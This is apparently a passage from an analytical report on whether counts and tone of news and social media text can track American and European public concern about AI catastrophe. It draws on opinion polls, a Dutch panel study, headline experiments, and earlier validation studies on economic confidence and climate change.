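YouGov recruits people who volunteer to take surveys online, then selects and weights them to resemble the population in age, education, past votes and other characteristics. It doesn't select or weight them by how often they use AI, which is related to how concerned they are. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the sample had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few people who never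 used AI, the published figure would be 2.6 points too high.

A constant error of this kind wouldn't affect the trend. But AI use has grown quickly, and people who fill in online surveys may have taken it up sooner than others, which would make the error change from year to year. This would be a composition effect like the ones in Google Books and on social media.

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll had live interviewers call random landlines and cell phones in March 2026. Of the 1,397 adults they reached, 80% were concerned about AI in general. Researchers at Rutgers University used an opt-in sample for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), but weighted it by internet use as well as the usual characteristics.

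Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. YouGov's list of nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023 included an alien invasion, and 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about it. One in ten were that concerned about all nine. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes from a list, only 2% picked aliens, while 16% picked AI and 55% picked nuclear war. The questions differ in other ways too, but having to choose clearly discourages people from endorsing everything. It is reasonable to treat the 25% for aliens as a rough measure of how much concern people will express about almost any catastrophe, and to compare the 46% for AI with it.

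Even a careful respondent has to decide what the question means. They could read "How concerned are you about the possibility" as a question about how much they worry, or about how bad the end of the human race would be. Most people would call the end of the human race very concerning even if they thought the chance was one in a million.

Wording doesn't always have a large effect. YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the open letter's warnings and 60% with arguments from both sides. In the first poll, about a week earlier, support was 69% with the same wording as the 61% version. The drop slightly exceeds the margin of error. It could have happened because the letter was more recent news during the first poll or because the two polls asked their questions in a different order.

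Such sensitivity is expected from people who haven't made up their minds. In August 2025, 40% of Americans told YouGov that they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, says that public opinion on AI is still forming "in real time". Respondents without a settled opinion may form one from the previous question or that morning's headlines. A poll taken during a week of extinction stories could therefore show a rise in concern that is gone a month later.

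Most of the series are also short. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most AI surveys give only a snapshot. It tracks two exceptions, both from YouGov, on worry about automation at work and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Neither covers catastrophe. YouGov's extinction series begins after ChatGPT's release and the open letter, so it has no baseline from before the subject became widely known. The Rutgers project has three waves, the first from October 2024.

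Surveys that follow the same people are even rarer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, using an online panel that it describes as probability-based, meaning that chance, not volunteering, determines who can join. But the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) presents the results as two sets of percentages, much like a repeated cross-section. A Dutch panel linked each person's level of worry to the news that person read, which none of the American series described here does.

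### The surveys beside the news

Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of articles about AI catastrophe from 2023 to 2026, so the surveys can only be compared with partial evidence about news coverage. The two match most closely for AI in general. The share of Americans who told Pew they were concerned rose from 38% to 52% between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over roughly the same period, AI coverage grew more than sixfold on the news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied. Coverage of ChatGPT probably mattered more to this rise in concern than coverage of extinction, since Pew asks about AI in daily life.

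The comparison is much less favorable for catastrophe itself. YouGov ran its first two polls between the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May 30, and its next in November, after the largest wave of extinction stories up to then. Concern slipped from 46% to 43% between the earlier polls and November, when it should have risen if the stories had caused lasting worry. The share who were not very or not at all concerned grew from 40% to 47%. Even allowing for weighting, that seven-point increase is far larger than sampling error would explain.

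These polls were taken seven months apart, so concern could have risen sharply in June and faded by the autumn. News and concern would then have moved together, but too briefly for the polls to detect. The more skeptical reading is that by April the people the warnings could reach had already heard them, and everyone else ignored the later warnings or grew tired of them.

British evidence favors the skeptical reading. In the week of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British media were full of warnings about the future of humanity. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned the risk to human survival. Half thought first of everyday matters like jobs and society. These figures were essentially the same as in an earlier poll. The result is more striking because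 a first thought is closer to attention than to worry, and news coverage should move attention most easily.

News coverage of AI catastrophe and public concern about it both seem to have fallen in 2024. Searches for "AI extinction" were below their May 2023 peak, and the 2024 American newspaper articles that Williams read were mostly about other dangers. YouGov's figure dropped to 36% by the end of the year. A text measure of catastrophe coverage would have got the direction right, but a measure of negative AI coverage in general might well have missed the fall.

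Surveys and searches diverged again in spring 2025. Concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, but searches for the subject had no new peak until August. The public's view of AI as a whole also worsened in those months. YouGov found that the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47%, and more people were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity. Workers' concern about their own jobs and pay stayed at about 35%. So people may have become more worried about extinction because they disliked AI more, without reading anything new about extinction. If so, a researcher who counted only articles that mention extinction would have missed the cause.

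AI catastrophe got more attention in the summer and autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac describes its September poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which are programs that act on their own in ways nobody authorized. Posts about an AI apocalypse were also going viral on X that month. YouGov mentioned rising concern in the title of its report on a poll from September 18 to 21, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

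Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals but did not rise among conservatives. In the September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some of this divide predates the summer's news, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned in February and March that a technology would end the human race.

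Newspapers would have been a poor guide to this split. From 2022 to 2024, right-biased news outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-biased ones. Their readers weren't clearly more worried in 2023, and by 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives. Nobody seems to have measured whether each side's coverage changed in the meantime.

Everyday attitudes toward AI didn't follow the news that autumn either. Much of the public apparently heard the warnings about rogue agents without changing its mind. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September, after the warnings. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*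 (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

YouGov's series covers only six separate months, so better news counts would help only a little. With six data points, a correlation between news and concern would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even that would not show which one influenced the other.

Surveys also affect the news counts they are compared with, because news outlets report on polls about extinction. On September 16, 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll. A classifier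 trained to detect fear would score "see risk" and "terrified" quite differently, but all three articles would count as catastrophe coverage. Researchers comparing surveys with news coverage should therefore first remove articles about polls from the count.

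## A Dutch panel that measured news and opinion together

News coverage and poll results can rise and fall together without the news having changed anyone's mind. A stronger test is to survey the same people repeatedly and estimate which news each of them saw. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT would set off a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate about a supposed threat, and whether the news would drive it.

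Dubèl and colleagues surveyed members of a Dutch online panel five times. The first wave had 2,216 people and the last had 1,128, of whom 750 passed the quality checks and had complete data. In the first wave, people reported which news outlets they used. In the other four, between January and October 2023, they answered questions about ChatGPT. For the same ten months, the researchers collected 2,056 distinct articles that mention ChatGPT from eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites. They counted print and online editions separately, which made 17 outlets.

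### Scoring the tone of an article

A program first picked out every sentence containing the word "ChatGPT" and translated it from Dutch into English, because the classifier worked only on English. The classifier then labeled each sentence as negative, neutral or positive toward ChatGPT. An article's score is

tone = share of positive sentences − share of negative sentences

An article with ten such sentences, three of them positive and five negative, scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. As a check, a human coder labeled 100 random sentences. Agreement with the classifier was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

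Sentences that call the chatbot "it" aren't counted. Fast and Horvitz used whole paragraphs because of this problem. As with the scores for Reddit posts, a negative score doesn't necessarily indicate fear.

Dubèl and colleagues also improvised two measures of how large an effect on society the articles implied. The first was the absolute value of the tone score, on the theory that strong praise and strong criticism both suggest that something matters. But an article with equal amounts of praise and criticism then scores zero, the same as an article with neither. The second was the share of "strong" words minus the share of "weak" words, according to an English dictionary that labels 1,902 words as strong and 755 as weak.

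### Linking the articles to each person

Respondents reported how many days a week they used each outlet. Dubèl and colleagues combined these answers with the articles from the four weeks before each wave, so that the news always came before the opinion:

amount of exposure = ln [sum over outlets of (days of use × number of ChatGPT articles)]

exposure to tone = sum over outlets of (days of use × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

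Suppose someone visits a news site seven days a week and reads a newspaper on two. The site published 10 articles on ChatGPT with an average tone of +0.1, and the newspaper published 20 with an average of −0.3. The amount is ln(70 + 40) ≈ 4.7, and the exposure to tone is 7 − 12 = −5, so this person's news was slightly negative overall.

A person who sees equal amounts of praise and criticism would score zero on tone, and so would someone who reads no news. Dubèl and colleagues avoided this problem by entering exposure to negative, neutral and positive coverage as three separate variables when they tested whether negative news made people more negative.

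### What changed in ten months

News attention to ChatGPT rose at first and then fell, ending slightly lower than it started. The tone showed no trend, although negative sentences became rarer and neutral ones more common. The table shows the survey answers. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions.

| 2023 | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
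| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Society will become (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Awareness kept growing while news coverage shrank, because people who have heard of ChatGPT seldom forget it. Article counts are therefore better compared with the number of people who have just learned of something than with the total who know about it. Of the people still unaware of ChatGPT at the previous wave, 38% had learned of it by the March–April wave, 39% by the next and 28% by the last.

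Dubèl and colleagues concluded that people came to expect a smaller effect on society and grew slightly more positive. But the average expected effect ended higher than it began. The mismatch comes from their statistical model, which predicts each answer from the same person's previous answer, with a weight of about 0.51. The first answers it can predict are from March–April, and these were higher than the ones before. Subtracting 0.51 times the previous average leaves about 2.71 in March–April, 2.45 in July–August and 2.51 in September–October. The model therefore shows a decline, although the average mostly jumped early and then levelled off. The growing optimism is likewise mostly a recovery from a dip in the spring.

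Part of the jump and the dip may be a composition effect like the one Rauchfleisch and colleagues found on Twitter, because many of the people who answered these questions in March–April had only recently heard of ChatGPT.

In every wave, the average respondent expected ChatGPT to make society slightly worse. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?*, an earlier paper by largely the same team, described the impact people expected as large and negative. Dubèl and colleagues called it neither particularly strong nor particularly negative, and saw no moral panic. An average of 3.6 on a seven-point scale can be described either way.

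### Exposure predicted awareness but not judgment

People who were likely to see more news about ChatGPT learned of it sooner. With the other variables at their averages, the model predicts that 54% of people one standard deviation above the mean in exposure would learn of ChatGPT between waves, compared with 45% of those one standard deviation below. The model adjusts for age, gender, education, television and social media use, digital skills and optimism about technology.

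The nine-point gap is mainly a difference between heavy and light news readers. Exposure is measured on a log scale with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the first group had roughly 37 times as much exposure as the second (e^(2 × 1.8) ≈ 37). If every outlet had doubled its ChatGPT coverage, everyone's score on that scale would have risen by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With the model's coefficient of 0.10, that would have raised the average person's chance of learning about ChatGPT from 49% to only about 51%. The study is good evidence that news readers hear about things first, but weaker evidence that awareness closely follows the number of articles.

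Exposure to negative news had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse (−0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04). If a person's exposure to negative news were one standard deviation higher, their rating would therefore differ by between −0.12 and +0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Positive news, neutral news and news that made ChatGPT sound important had no clear effect either.

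In this panel, the volume of news was linked to people's awareness, but its tone was not linked to their judgments. If the same holds for AI catastrophe, a surge in stories about extinction would mean that more people had heard of the idea, not that more people feared it.

American data suggest that awareness of AI risk and worry about it don't always rise and fall together. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys of 300 people who were asked to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, after that summer's news about rogue agents. That share never fell, whereas concern in YouGov's polls dropped in 2024 before recovering. The samples are small, so the rise from 12% to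 15% could be chance, but the overall increase is far too large for that. The Observatory suspects media attention was one cause of the latest rise but didn't measure it.

### How much weight the Dutch result can bear

The exposure scores are the weakest part of the study. People reported their news habits once, in the first wave, and nobody recorded which articles they read. Someone can visit a news site every day and skip every story about chatbots. The reports of news use also contain random error. Zeppelin Universität's *Neue Publikation in der Communication Methods and Measures* summarizes a meta-analysis by Michael Scharkow that puts the reliability of adults' reports at 0.72, where 1 would mean no such error.

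Random error in a predictor makes its effect look smaller. In a simple model with standardized variables, the effect is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true effect of 0.10 would appear as about 0.085. That reduction alone couldn't hide a large effect, but errors in the tone scores shrink it further. So does the gap between visiting a site and reading a particular article, and nobody has measured that gap here. *Linkage Analysis Revised* describes newer studies that record what people see, through tracking software, screenshots or donated data. A null result from such a study would be much more convincing.

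Machine translation is another source of error. If the human coder checked the English sentences rather than the Dutch originals, the agreement of 0.78 does not measure whether irony or nuance was lost in translation.

The model could also have missed an early effect. It tests whether news changed people's opinions since the previous wave, so anything they absorbed before January or February is already part of their starting opinions. The tone of the news also hardly changed over the ten months, which gave readers little to react to. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that because no moral panic occurred, their data can't show whether the news would cause one.

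The sample shrank a great deal, though dropout doesn't seem to have changed its makeup much. Between the second and fifth waves, the average age rose from 53.1 to 54.4 and the share with higher education fell from 41% to 39%. Dubèl and colleagues also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT in one wave and said they hadn't in a later one, because they suspected that some had learned to skip questions this way. This is reasonable, but it means the data can't show anyone going from aware of ChatGPT to unaware. The questionnaire also mentioned ChatGPT, so some people who became aware of it between waves may have first heard of it from the survey.

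The panel's biggest limitation for studying AI catastrophe is that it wasn't about catastrophe. Someone who expects ChatGPT to make society worse may be thinking of cheating in schools. The question also measured what people believed, not how worried they were.

The same design would be hard to use for AI catastrophe because few articles mention it. If 3% of the 2,056 articles had done so, that would be about 62 articles, or one per outlet every three months. In most four-week windows, most outlets would have published none, and the researchers would have had almost no differences in exposure to compare.

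### Other surveys that link media use and attitudes

No other study seems to have linked the content of AI news to the same people's attitudes over time. *Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* followed 5,110 Americans over two waves and found that social media use predicted more positive attitudes toward algorithms, facial recognition and driverless vehicles. But it didn't measure what people saw there, so we don't know whether they saw praise of AI, warnings about it or neither.

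*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, a survey of 1,000 American adults, seems to contradict the Dutch result. People who consumed more news, especially on television, were more worried about AI's role in misinformation during the 2024 election. Respondents answered only once, so worry may have led people to watch more news rather than the reverse. The survey also measured worry about a specific danger, and news may influence that worry more than it influences a general judgment about society.

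*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that the framing and tone of news influence opinion. The studies it cites include a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which found a small effect. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message and 55% among those who read a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

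### Do extinction headlines change minds?

In an experiment, researchers don't have to guess what people read, because they choose it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the largest test, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in writing style.

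Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, the ten-point result could easily be due to chance.

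Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the result was borderline after correction and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results concern individuals, and that talk of extinction could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

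Although Hoes and Gilardi write about "concern", the results they report are ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, which are beliefs and not worry.

Other researchers did ask about concern, and found much bigger changes. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from the Economist. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes a similar study of articles and videos with American and Dutch participants. That study had no control group, since everyone saw the material and answered the same questions before and after. People who are asked the same question again right after reading a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher expects, so some of the increase in such studies probably comes from politeness.

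The source of a warning may also matter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's project with 1,200 Americans, found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to raising people's perception of the risk. A count of articles gives a warning from a trusted newspaper the same weight as one from a website few readers believe.

The experiments and the Dutch panel don't necessarily conflict. Seeing five extinction headlines in a row is much stronger exposure than a few weeks of ordinary news about a chatbot, and the experimenters measured its effect within the same survey. A small change in belief could be real and still fade before a poll a month later. To test whether it fades, researchers would have to question the same participants again after several weeks.

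## Tests against long survey series on the economy and climate change

There are few polls on AI catastrophe, but the University of Michigan has surveyed Americans about the economy since the 1950s, and pollsters asked about climate change in at least 74 national surveys between 2002 and 2010. Researchers have therefore been able to test text measures much more thoroughly on these subjects than on AI.

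### Tweets about jobs

The best-known test is by O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*. They compared tweets with consumer confidence, which is how optimistic people feel about the economy and their own finances. From a billion tweets posted in 2008 and 2009, they kept those containing the word "jobs". They then used a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words to score each day:

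score = "jobs" tweets with a positive word / "jobs" tweets with a negative word

The scoring was crude and counted thousands of tweets as positive just for using the future tense, because the word list includes the noun "will" as a positive word. O'Connor and colleagues argued that such errors cancel out over many tweets. That is reasonable if the errors stay the same over time, but the number of tweets grew fiftyfold in those two years, and the people writing them probably changed too.

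The score fluctuated from day to day, so the researchers averaged each day with the days before it. With a 15-day average, the correlation with Gallup's daily index of economic confidence was 0.73. A 30-day average raised it to 0.79 at the best time lag. The correlation with the Michigan index was 0.64, using 30-day averages and tweets from 50 days before each survey. The tweets were a weaker guide to the Michigan index than Gallup's index was, which had a correlation of 0.86 with it at its own best settings.

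However, the correlation with Gallup's index fell to 0.10 when the researchers searched for "job" instead of "jobs", and to 0.07 when they searched for "economy". If the tweets reflected confidence in the economy, those containing "job" would probably have tracked the index too.

The same study shows that a count of mentions can be misleading. During the 2008 election campaign, tweets mentioning Barack Obama became more common as his support in the polls grew (a correlation of 0.79). Tweets mentioning his opponent, John McCain, also became more common as Obama's support grew (0.74). Both counts probably followed the amount of election news, most of which was good for Obama.

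### Why unrelated series correlate

Two series that both rise over time will usually be correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. For example, the number of articles on AI catastrophe in a local newspaper might rise over the same years as the number of ramen restaurants in the city.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Restaurants | 20 | 24 | 28 | 27 | 26 |

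The correlation is 0.72. It is high because a correlation compares each value with the average of its own series, and both series start below their averages and end above them. But the correlation between their year-to-year changes is zero. The articles change by +4, −1, +4 and −1, and the restaurants by +4, +4, −1 and −1.

More data can make the problem worse. If both patterns of change repeat for another four years, the correlation between the series rises to 0.88, while the correlation between the changes stays at zero.

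Smoothing adds to the problem because it leaves few independent values, so a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Two years of daily tweets contain only about 24 separate 30-day periods, although they provide 730 days of data. The 30-day averages for neighboring days share 29 of their 30 days.

Comparing changes is a stricter test, but it can miss a real relationship. The change between two polls includes the sampling errors of both, which can hide a small shift in opinion. The test therefore works best with large surveys, or over periods long enough for opinion to shift a lot.

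### The same tweets under other choices

Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, repeated the test with a different collection of "jobs" tweets. For 2008 and 2009, they found a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index, almost the same as in the original test. They then varied the details of the test.

When they subtracted negative tweets from positive ones and divided by all "jobs" tweets, the correlation dropped to 0.00. The idea of consumer confidence gives researchers no reason to prefer one formula over the other, yet the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 500 "jobs" tweets each day, with 100 positive and 50 negative on Monday, and 60 positive and 20 negative on Tuesday. The ratio of positive to negative tweets rises from 2 to 3, but the difference between them falls from 10% of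 all "jobs" tweets to 8%.

Conrad and colleagues also sorted the tweets by subject, expecting those about the economy to match the survey best. Using the original formula, the correlation with the survey was only 0.17 for tweets about news and politics and −0.23 for those about people's own jobs. Job advertisements had the highest correlation, 0.71, which could be because employers hire more in good times, but it fell to −0.24 with the other formula.

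The match also came and went over time. These are the correlations for all "jobs" tweets within each year, with 2014 ending in June:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

If Twitter had gradually become less representative, the correlations should have declined steadily. They didn't.

Finally, the researchers measured comovement, the share of periods in which both series move in the same direction:

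comovement = periods in which both rise or both fall / all periods

Unrelated series should score about 0.5. For 2008 and 2009, the score was 0.47 for daily changes, 0.52 for weekly changes and 0.70 for monthly changes. The monthly score fell to 0.61 when each month started on the 2nd instead of the 1st. With only 23 monthly changes, coin tosses would score at least 0.70 about 5% of the time and at least 0.61 about 20% of the time, so the one-day shift makes the monthly result much less notable.

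Conrad and colleagues concluded that the original relationship was probably a coincidence. Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, had also found that the match varied greatly over time, but it seemed to appear when the economy was volatile. The match was closest for people's views of how the national economy had recently changed, and weaker for views of their own finances. The yearly correlations don't fit the volatility explanation very well, since the correlation was only 0.21 in 2008, a year of financial crisis.

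Other studies have had mixed results. *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016) scored the happiness of tweets containing "job", the word that had failed in the original study. Its link with the Michigan index grew much stronger from 2011, around the time the link for "jobs" was fading. Results for newspaper text also vary with the word list. In *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text* (2024), the correlation between pessimism in economic news and the Michigan index ranges from −0.61 to −0.29 across four word lists.

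### A test with irrelevant words

Dutch researchers found one of the highest correlations, 0.88, between the national survey of consumer confidence and their index of the tone of Dutch social media posts from 2010 to 2013 (*On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data*, 2019). But Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media* (2021) that messages selected for containing the Dutch for "the" or "a" matched the survey as well as messages about the economy did. A bad economy may make people gloomier about everything, or the two series may just have had similar trends.

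Ferg and colleagues turned this observation into a general test. They compared the tone of tweets containing "Trump" with the president's approval rating from January 2017 to August 2019. They tried all 2,745 combinations of smoothing windows up to 45 days and lags up to 30 days in either direction, and the best one gave a correlation of 0.516.

The researchers then ran the same search on 497 other words and symbols. Of these, 23 (about 4.6%) did better than "Trump", including "wanted", "enough" and "17". The result for "Trump" is better than those for most irrelevant words, but only slightly better than chance would often produce after so much searching. The best settings were the longest window and the longest lag that the researchers allowed, so longer ones might have produced a higher correlation.

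This test would be easy to apply to AI. A researcher who finds that articles about AI catastrophe match a survey of worry should repeat the search with several hundred unrelated terms. The match deserves attention only if very few of those terms match the survey as closely.

### Predicting new data

A researcher who chooses the words, smoothing and lag after seeing the survey can nearly always find a good fit. Predicting a survey's results before it takes place removes this freedom. But the prediction also has to be more accurate than simply assuming that opinion will stay the same.

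O'Connor and colleagues tried to forecast Gallup's index 30 days ahead, using only data that would have been available at the time. Forecasts from tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual results. Forecasts from the index's own earlier value did better, at 0.804, and using both raised the correlation only to 0.810.

*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) reports a better test. The researchers compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey in which about 2,000 people reported the emotions they had felt. They registered their method and predictions in advance, then checked the predictions against data from after October 2020.

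| Emotion and method | Correlation up to October 2020 | Correlation in the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Sad, word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad, classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared, word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared, classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Sadness passed the test, but the correlations for fear fell sharply from the earlier period, and the classifier's correlation of 0.30 could be due to chance. Fear had seemed easier to track in the earlier period, which included the start of the pandemic, when fear spiked both on Twitter and in the survey.

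A drop like this can happen even if the text measure hasn't become worse. Suppose 20% of people are scared in an average week. In a survey of 2,000, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the true share typically varies by 5 points, a perfect text measure would have a correlation of 0.98 with the survey. If the true share varies by only 1 point, the correlation would be at most about 0.75, because much of the movement in the survey would be sampling error. This may also be why tweets seemed to match surveys better when the economy was volatile.

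Surveys don't agree perfectly with each other either. Garcia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between parallel weekly polls of support for Joe Biden. By that standard, the result for sadness is excellent. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021) also found a strong match in Austria between a daily mood survey and the tone of posts on Twitter and a newspaper's forum during the pandemic.

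Garcia and colleagues suggest that emotions may be easier to track than opinions because emotions depend less on demographics and ideology. People also write about the feelings of others: tweets with words for fear were 62% more likely than others to refer to a third person. A small group of users may therefore describe the mood of many people who never post.

### Climate coverage and climate concern

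Fear of AI catastrophe is more like concern about climate change than like views of the economy, because the first two are about a large future danger that most people learn about from others. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern. The surveys used 14 different questions and covered 84,086 people in total, according to CJR's *What Drives Public Opinion About Climate Change?* (2012).

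The researchers combined the survey questions using a method that compares each question only with itself at other dates. If agreement with one question rises from 40% to 44% and agreement with another from 60% to 66%, both have risen by a tenth, and so does the index. The questions can be worded differently as long as pollsters repeat each wording. The same method could join some of the short American series on AI, although it would hide the difference between fear of extinction and general dislike of AI.

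Concern was steady until 2005, peaked in late 2007 and was back at its 2002 level by 2010. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* reports the same pattern in Gallup polls, where the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010. News coverage rose and fell at about the same time. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle said that coverage peaked in 2007 and 2008 and then fell to about its 2002 level.

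Brulle and colleagues counted climate stories on three television networks, in the New York Times and in three news magazines, without judging their tone, and found that concern was higher when there was more coverage. This supports using article counts to track concern. But coverage largely followed what politicians did and how the economy was doing. The strongest influences on concern were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised it, and votes by Republicans against environmental laws, which lowered it. Unemployment and economic growth also mattered a great deal. So news coverage could be a useful indicator of concern even if it caused little of it, but the indicator might fail if journalists began to cover the subject for other reasons.

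One of the strongest predictors was a text count, the number of times the New York Times mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. Any series that rose in 2006 and faded a few years later would have fitted the same curve, so the fit doesn't show that the film alarmed people, although it may have. The study covers 36 quarters, but concern rose and fell only once in that time, so the data provide much less evidence than 36 independent observations would.

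The study also has a problem like the one with the tweets. When the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to their model, no other factor had a statistically significant effect. They left the previous quarter's concern out of their main results, citing work by the political scientist Christopher Achen showing that including past values can wrongly hide the effects of other factors that have trends of their own. This is a legitimate defense of their conclusions about causes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use news counts to track concern, because the data give no clear evidence that the counts add information beyond the last survey.

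Later work supports the role of politicians. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle) extended the series to 2013 and again found that coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy. But with a few more years of data and a new method, it also found that weather affected concern, which the earlier study had ruled out.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) compares a computer analysis of news content with nearly 200 polls going back to 1986. Merkley and Stecula measured skepticism about climate science rather than concern. Messages from party leaders in the news, especially Democrats, were correlated with changes in skepticism, and Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans became more skeptical in reaction to these messages. If they are right, the same article can alarm some readers and make others more dismissive, so the number of articles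 could rise while average concern stayed level.

### How AI catastrophe compares

Text matched surveys best when people's feelings changed a lot, when they were living through the cause, and when surveys were frequent enough to record the change. The pandemic met all three conditions, but fear of AI catastrophe meets few of them. Americans' concern about AI catastrophe has moved by as much as ten percentage points, which is enough to detect, although the main survey series covers only six separate months.

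AI catastrophe is also a future danger, which seems to make concern about it harder to track. Fronzetti Colladon, Grippa and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Antecedents of Consumer Confidence through Semantic Network Analysis*, studied almost 1.3 million Italian news articles and found that economic words predicted people's views of the present better than their expectations for the future. One advantage for tracking is that AI catastrophe concerns society as a whole rather than people's private circumstances. While tweets still matched survey results, they matched views of the national economy better than people's views of their own finances.

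The climate studies suggest that researchers should count politicians' statements about AI catastrophe separately from other coverage, and separately for each party. This would have helped little when few politicians mentioned the subject, but it is more promising now that American liberals and conservatives have begun to diverge in how much they worry about it.

Researchers could start testing text measures on new data now. Before each new poll on whether AI will end the human race, they could publish a forecast based on a fixed set of search terms and a fixed formula. In YouGov's series, always guessing the previous result would have produced an average error of 3.2 points. Because of sampling error, even someone who knew the true level of concern would miss a typical poll by about 1.6 points. A useful text measure would need an average error between those two figures, and it would take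 many more polls to show that such a result wasn't luck.
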